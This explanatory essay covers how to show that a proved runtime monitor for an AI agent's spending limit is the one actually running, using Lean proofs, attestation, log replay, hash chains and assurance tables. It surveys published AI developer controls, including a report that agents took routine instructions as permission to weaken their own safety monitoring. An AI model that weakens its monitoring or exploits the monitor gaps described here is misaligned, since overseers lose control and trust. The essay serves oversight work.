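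A monitor in the operating system often lacks information that is explicit in a tool call. It may detect that a program has contacted the bank, but not whether the payment was for 30 units or 200. Network system calls reveal only a numerical address, so Tether uses a proxy to read the rest of each request. So far, that proxy can decrypt secure web traffic only for simulated services. For a spending limit, it makes sense to have a monitor at the payment tool check the amount and have the operating system block every other connection from the agent to the bank.

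## Showing that the running monitor is the one that was proved

A monitor at the payment tool protects the budget only if the process running there is the one that was proved and tested. If an operator starts last month's binary, or a settings file raises the limit from 100 units to 1,000, the proofs and test reports will not change. To rule out such mismatches, the operator needs an unbroken series of checks from the proof to the live process.

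### From the proof to the live process

The first step is the build, which should recheck every proof from source and stop if one fails. A proof can pass and still depend on an unwanted assumption, so the build should also list the axioms behind each theorem, as LeanGuard's script does. In Lean, the command `#print axioms within_limit` lists the axioms behind the theorem `within_limit`, and an entry called `sorryAx` means part of the proof is missing.

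A list of axioms won't reveal that someone has changed the theorem. When AI agents moved CompCert to Lean, some statements became "True", which can be proved without any suspicious axiom. The build should compare each statement with a copy that a person has approved. Including one false theorem that the checker has to reject also helps. IronFleet's build program, which reported success after its prover had crashed, would have failed that test.

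The next step is to make the build reproducible, so that anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets an identical binary. Ordinary builds often differ because tools write the time or a folder name into the file. Once the team has removed such differences, two people can build the monitor on separate machines and compare cryptographic hashes. If the hashes match, neither machine has added anything that the other did not. This check does not catch a compiler fault, because both machines reproduce it.

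The team then signs a statement listing the binary's hash, the source version, the tool versions and the results of the proofs and tests. The signature shows who vouches for the release, but not which binary any server is running.

Remote attestation fills that gap. The server contains a security chip with registers that software can extend but can't set to a value of its choice. As the machine starts, each stage hashes the next one before running it, and the chip updates a register:

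new value = *H*(old value ∥ *H*(component)),

where *H* is a hash function and ∥ joins two strings. The components include the firmware, the operating system, the monitor and its settings file. To check the server, a verifier elsewhere sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs this number and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier compares the values with those it expects from the signed release. Because the number is new each time, the server can't send an old answer.

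Attestation identifies what the machine loaded. It can't detect a program that an attacker altered in memory afterwards, or settings that the monitor later reread without measuring them. It also depends on the chip and the first piece of start-up code. A faulty monitor passes attestation as easily as a correct one, since the chip only compares fingerprints.

The team can make the check more useful by giving the server the bank key only when its registers match the signed release. Last month's binary would then start but be unable to make payments.

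Finally, a log should record each decision, the facts the monitor used, and the hashes of the policy and settings in force, so that someone can work out months later which rule the monitor was applying. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) attaches a hash of the policy set to every decision for this reason.

### Which settings a proof covers

Even a correctly identified binary may lie outside the proof, because a proof applies to particular hardware and build settings. *Verified Configurations* lists nine such combinations for the seL4 kernel. The table shows their state in May 2026, with a dash where no proof is listed. Integrity means that programs can't change data without permission, and confidentiality means that they can't read it without permission. The fast path is a quicker route through the kernel for common messages, and MCS is an extension for real-time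 systems.

| Configuration and hardware | C code follows the specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM, Sabre Lite | Yes, with fast path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARM, i.MX8MM | Yes, with fast path | – | – | – |
| ARM_HYP, Tegra TK1 | Yes, with fast path | – | – | – |
| ARM_HYP, Exynos5 | Yes, with fast path | – | – | – |
| AARCH64, Jetson TX2 | Yes, with fast path | In progress | In progress | – |
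| RISCV64, HiFive | Yes, fast path in progress | Yes | Yes | – |
| X64 | Yes, without fast path | – | – | – |
| ARM_MCS, Sabre Lite | In progress, design level done | – | – | – |
| RISCV64_MCS, HiFive | In progress, design level done | – | – | – |

Only the Sabre Lite configuration has every proof. An engineer who moves a system from that board to an ordinary 64-bit PC keeps the proof about the C code but loses the fast path, both security proofs and the binary proof. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't give anyone a verified kernel. seL4's *Supported platforms* also distinguishes "FC", which means only that the functional correctness proofs are complete, from "Verified", which includes the security proofs.

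None of the nine configurations covers start-up, the debugging interfaces, the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, or running the kernel on several processor cores. seL4's developers have found defects in the multicore mode.

The seL4 project's pages don't fully agree. In a general statement, the project claims binary correctness for both ARM and 64-bit RISC-V, but the list includes it only for the Sabre Lite. The ageing of the binary-proof tools may explain the difference. The list may also be out of date on 64-bit Arm, for which Barry has described new security proofs. Where two pages disagree, relying on the narrower claim is safer until the developers can point to a proof for the exact version in use.

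seL4 makes one part of this easy to check. Each configuration has its own settings file, and a build produces both the binary and the C source after preprocessing, which is the text the proofs are about. Comparing this text with the copy used in the proof exposes any setting that changed the code. A team with its own monitor can publish the same kind of list, giving the processor, compiler version and settings that its evidence covers.

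### Replaying recorded decisions

In replay, someone runs logged decisions through the proven definitions again and compares the answers. Suppose the log shows that, with 60 units spent, the monitor allowed a request for 30 and another for 200. In Lean, the replay could state each decision as a small theorem:

```
example : allow 60 30 = true := by decide
example : allow 60 200 = true := by decide
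```

Lean accepts the first and rejects the second, because 260 is more than 100. The compiled monitor must have behaved differently from the model, perhaps because of an `implemented_by` replacement like `add8`. Replaying with `decide` catches the fault because it uses the logical definition, whereas rerunning the compiled program would repeat the fault and report a match.

Sankar and colleagues replayed LeanGuard's runs on the customer-service tasks in Lean and reproduced all 7,720 live decisions. They also checked each of the 1,613 denials as a theorem. The allowed calls matter more for a safety claim, but the paper reports only that the replay gave the same answer for those. By the 3/*n* rule, 7,720 matches imply a disagreement rate below about 0.04% on similar calls, though calls within one conversation aren't independent.

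Replay can't detect what isn't in the log. If a script pays the bank directly, the log contains no decision about that payment to replay. Replay also misses false facts, because it uses the same recorded total as the monitor did. Sankar and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they replayed runs that had used no monitor. They couldn't tell whether customers had confirmed each action, so their count of forbidden calls is a minimum.

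Someone may also change the log afterwards. A common defence is a hash chain, which Mohsenzadegan and colleagues define as

*hᵢ* = SHA256(*hᵢ*₋₁ ∥ *Rᵢ*),

where *Rᵢ* is the *i*-th record. Changing record 2 changes *h*₂, which no longer fits the stored *h*₃. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore require the latest hash to be signed or kept somewhere the attacker can't write.

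Each record has to go through the policy that applied at the time, so the log needs the policy's hash and the time of the decision. The owner can also replay old records through a proposed policy to see which past payments it would have denied. For example, if the owner wants to lower the limit from 100 to 80, the replay will show that the new rule would have denied the payment that raised the total from 60 to 90.

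### Proof of Execution and its assumptions

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, turn such records into a signed certificate for a whole run. A planner, which may be a language model, proposes actions under a contract that sets out what it may do. A Gateway allows or denies each action, an Effector carries it out, and a Recorder keeps the log. A validator issues the certificate only if:

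- the run began with a signed permission under a contract that was current;
- every action with an outside effect follows a signed Gateway decision that covers it;
- no recorded effect follows from a denial;
- the signatures, hash chain and order of the log are intact;
- the recorded inputs match those declared for the run.

The main theorem limits an attacker's chance of getting a valid certificate for a run that broke one of the system's guarantees. With secure signatures and hashes, that chance is at most

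a negligible amount + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The three ε terms are the chances that the log is incomplete, that a decision used an undeclared input, and that the Recorder's clock went wrong. They come from three of the paper's seven named assumptions. The table applies all seven to the spending limit.

| Assumption | It fails if |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge signatures | An attacker fakes a decision by the Gateway |
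| Nobody can find hash collisions | An attacker swaps in a different record with the same hash |
| There is one Gateway, and its key is safe | An attacker signs permissions with the Gateway's key |
| The Recorder's key is safe | An attacker rewrites the log and signs it again |
| The log is complete | A payment goes out with no record |
| Every decision declares its inputs | The monitor used an exchange rate that nobody recorded |
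| The Recorder's clock never runs backwards | An expired contract appears current |

Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three ε terms, which depend on how well an organization manages its keys, software and clocks. If there is a 1% chance that a payment goes unrecorded, the bound can't fall below 1%, however strong the signatures are. The theorem is still useful because it specifies what the deployment has to achieve.

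They also show how to get a complete log. Only the Effector may hold credentials that can change anything, and it must have the Recorder's signed acknowledgement before it acts. This argument fails if a key leaks. Because the payment is recorded before it is made, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened, so someone still has to compare the log with the bank's records.

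In 10,000 trials of each kind of attack on a prototype, the validator rejected every altered log and every action that had skipped the Gateway. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms only that the mechanism works, because the checks reject such logs by construction. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run.

The certificate identifies the contract, the log, the recorded inputs and the signing key, but not the Gateway's binary. A valid certificate therefore shows that something holding the Gateway's key allowed each action, and that could be an unproved program. Attestation could close this gap by releasing the key only to a machine that has loaded the proved monitor.

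### What AI developers publish about their controls

OpenAI has described its own controls in several documents since September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to be equally rigorous about AI models.

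In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that both the model and its safeguards are reviewed before each move to the next stage. OpenAI also continually tests the containment of its research environment by having its strongest models try to break out.

The halt system is the control closest to a monitor in the sense used here. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if Control Room itself fails. It acts in the servers that run the models, so, as 日本時事新聞 notes, it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having a stop function. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. In an incident on 20 September, monitoring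 flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the job ran for another 2.5 hours.

In October, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring. Outside assessors may give a more independent account. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

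METR, which evaluates AI models, had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and material withheld from the public suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists a section of the risk report on an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which is a failure of complete mediation.

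None of these publications seems to link running code to a proved model. OpenAI's halt system shows what such a link would involve. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because the servers temporarily store permission check results. Suppose that every output needs a stored permission, that permissions expire within 35 seconds, and that Control Room issues none after a stop. If someone stops a job at time *T*, its last permission dates from *T* or earlier and expires by *T* + 35 seconds, so the job produces no output after that. This proof is short, but it is hard to show that every server checks for a permission, that none keeps one too long, and that the settings in use match those in the model.

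### An assurance argument for the spending limit

A team can set out the same kind of argument for the spending monitor. Suppose the team writes the monitor in Lean, using the rule that reserves money before paying, and runs it on one server with the payment tool. Let *A* be the money actually spent, *s* the recorded spending and *r* the amount reserved. The claim is that *A* never exceeds 100, and it follows from two inequalities:

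*A* ≤ *s* + *r* ≤ 100.

The second inequality is about the monitor, and the policy, theorem and software rows of the table support it. The first is about the control layer around the monitor and depends on the facts, routes and payments rows. The evidence column lists what the team would have to produce.

| Link | Claim | Evidence | What would refute it | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to policy | The owner wants at most 100 units spent, fees included | The owner has decided sample cases, including one where a fee brings the total to 101 | A case the owner would decide differently | The samples include the cases that matter |
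| Policy to theorem | *s* + *r* ≤ 100 after any sequence of requests | A proof that each build rechecks, with its axioms and approved statement | A sequence that passes 100, or an unexpected axiom | Lean's proof checker is sound |
| Theorem to source | The monitor runs the definitions in the theorem | A search for `extern` and `implemented_by` | A replacement in the monitor's code with no proof | Replacements inside Lean's own library are correct |
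| Source to binary | The binary gives the same answers as the definitions | Differential tests, with mutation analysis to measure their strength, and replay | One request with two different answers | The compilers and runtime are right on untested inputs |
| Binary to release | The released file comes from this source | Matching hashes from two separate builds, and a signature | A third build with a different hash | The builders don't share a compromised tool |
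| Release to process | The server has loaded this file with these settings | Attestation with a fresh random number | A register value that doesn't match | The chip is honest, and nothing has altered the program in memory |
| Facts | *s* and *r* include every payment made or under way | Tests of the adapter, and a daily comparison with the bank | An unexplained difference from the bank's balance | The bank's figures are right and arrive in time |
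| Routes | No payment avoids the monitor | Only the control layer has the bank key, and nothing gets through when the monitor denies everything | A payment at the bank with no matching decision | The key hasn't leaked |
| Payments | The tool pays only the approved amount, once | Tests with lost replies, crashes and simultaneous requests | A payment that differs from its approval | The bank rejects duplicates of the same payment |
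| Records | The log is complete and unaltered | A hash chain whose latest hash is stored elsewhere, and a comparison with the bank | A broken chain, or a payment with no record | The Recorder's key is safe |

The rows differ greatly in strength. The theorem covers every possible sequence of requests, while the binary row, two below it, covers only the inputs somebody tried. A better proof can't make up for a weak adapter, because a weak adapter could let *A* exceed *s* + *r* even while *s* + *r* stays below 100. The daily comparison with the bank can detect an overspend but comes too late to prevent it.

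Some changes affect only part of the argument. In the next table, a new compiler means a new version of Lean, which also includes a new proof checker. "Settings" covers the limit, the bank account and what the monitor does when something fails.

| Link | New policy | New compiler | Changed payment tool | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to policy | Redo | Keep | Redo if amounts change meaning | Redo |
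| Policy to theorem | Redo | Recheck | Keep | Redo if the theorem covers only the old limit |
| Theorem to source | Redo | Redo | Keep | Keep |
| Source to binary | Redo | Redo | Redo if the adapter changes | Rerun tests |
| Binary to release | Redo | Redo | Redo if the adapter changes | Sign the new settings |
| Release to process | Redo | Redo | Redo if the adapter changes | Redo |
| Facts | Redo if the rule needs new facts | Rerun tests | Redo | Redo |
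| Routes | Redo if the rule covers new actions | Rerun tests | Redo | Redo |
| Payments | Rerun tests | Rerun tests | Redo | Redo |
| Records | Replay old records under the new rule | Replay old records | Redo if the records change | Log the new hash |

The team can save work by proving the theorem for every limit *L* instead of only for 100. Changing the limit from 100 to 80 then needs the owner's approval, a new signature and fresh attestation, but no new proof.

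A change to the payment tool is the easiest to miss, because it can break the argument without changing anything in the monitor. Suppose the tool takes amounts in hundredths of a unit, so the adapter divides each amount by 100 before passing it to the monitor. The tool's developers then switch to whole units, but the adapter still divides by 100. When the agent asks to pay 200, the adapter reports 2, the monitor correctly allows 2, and the tool pays 200. The proof still checks, the binary's hash still matches, and replay reproduces the decision. The team should record the version of the tool's interface along with the policy and settings, and have the control layer refuse to pay when that version changes.
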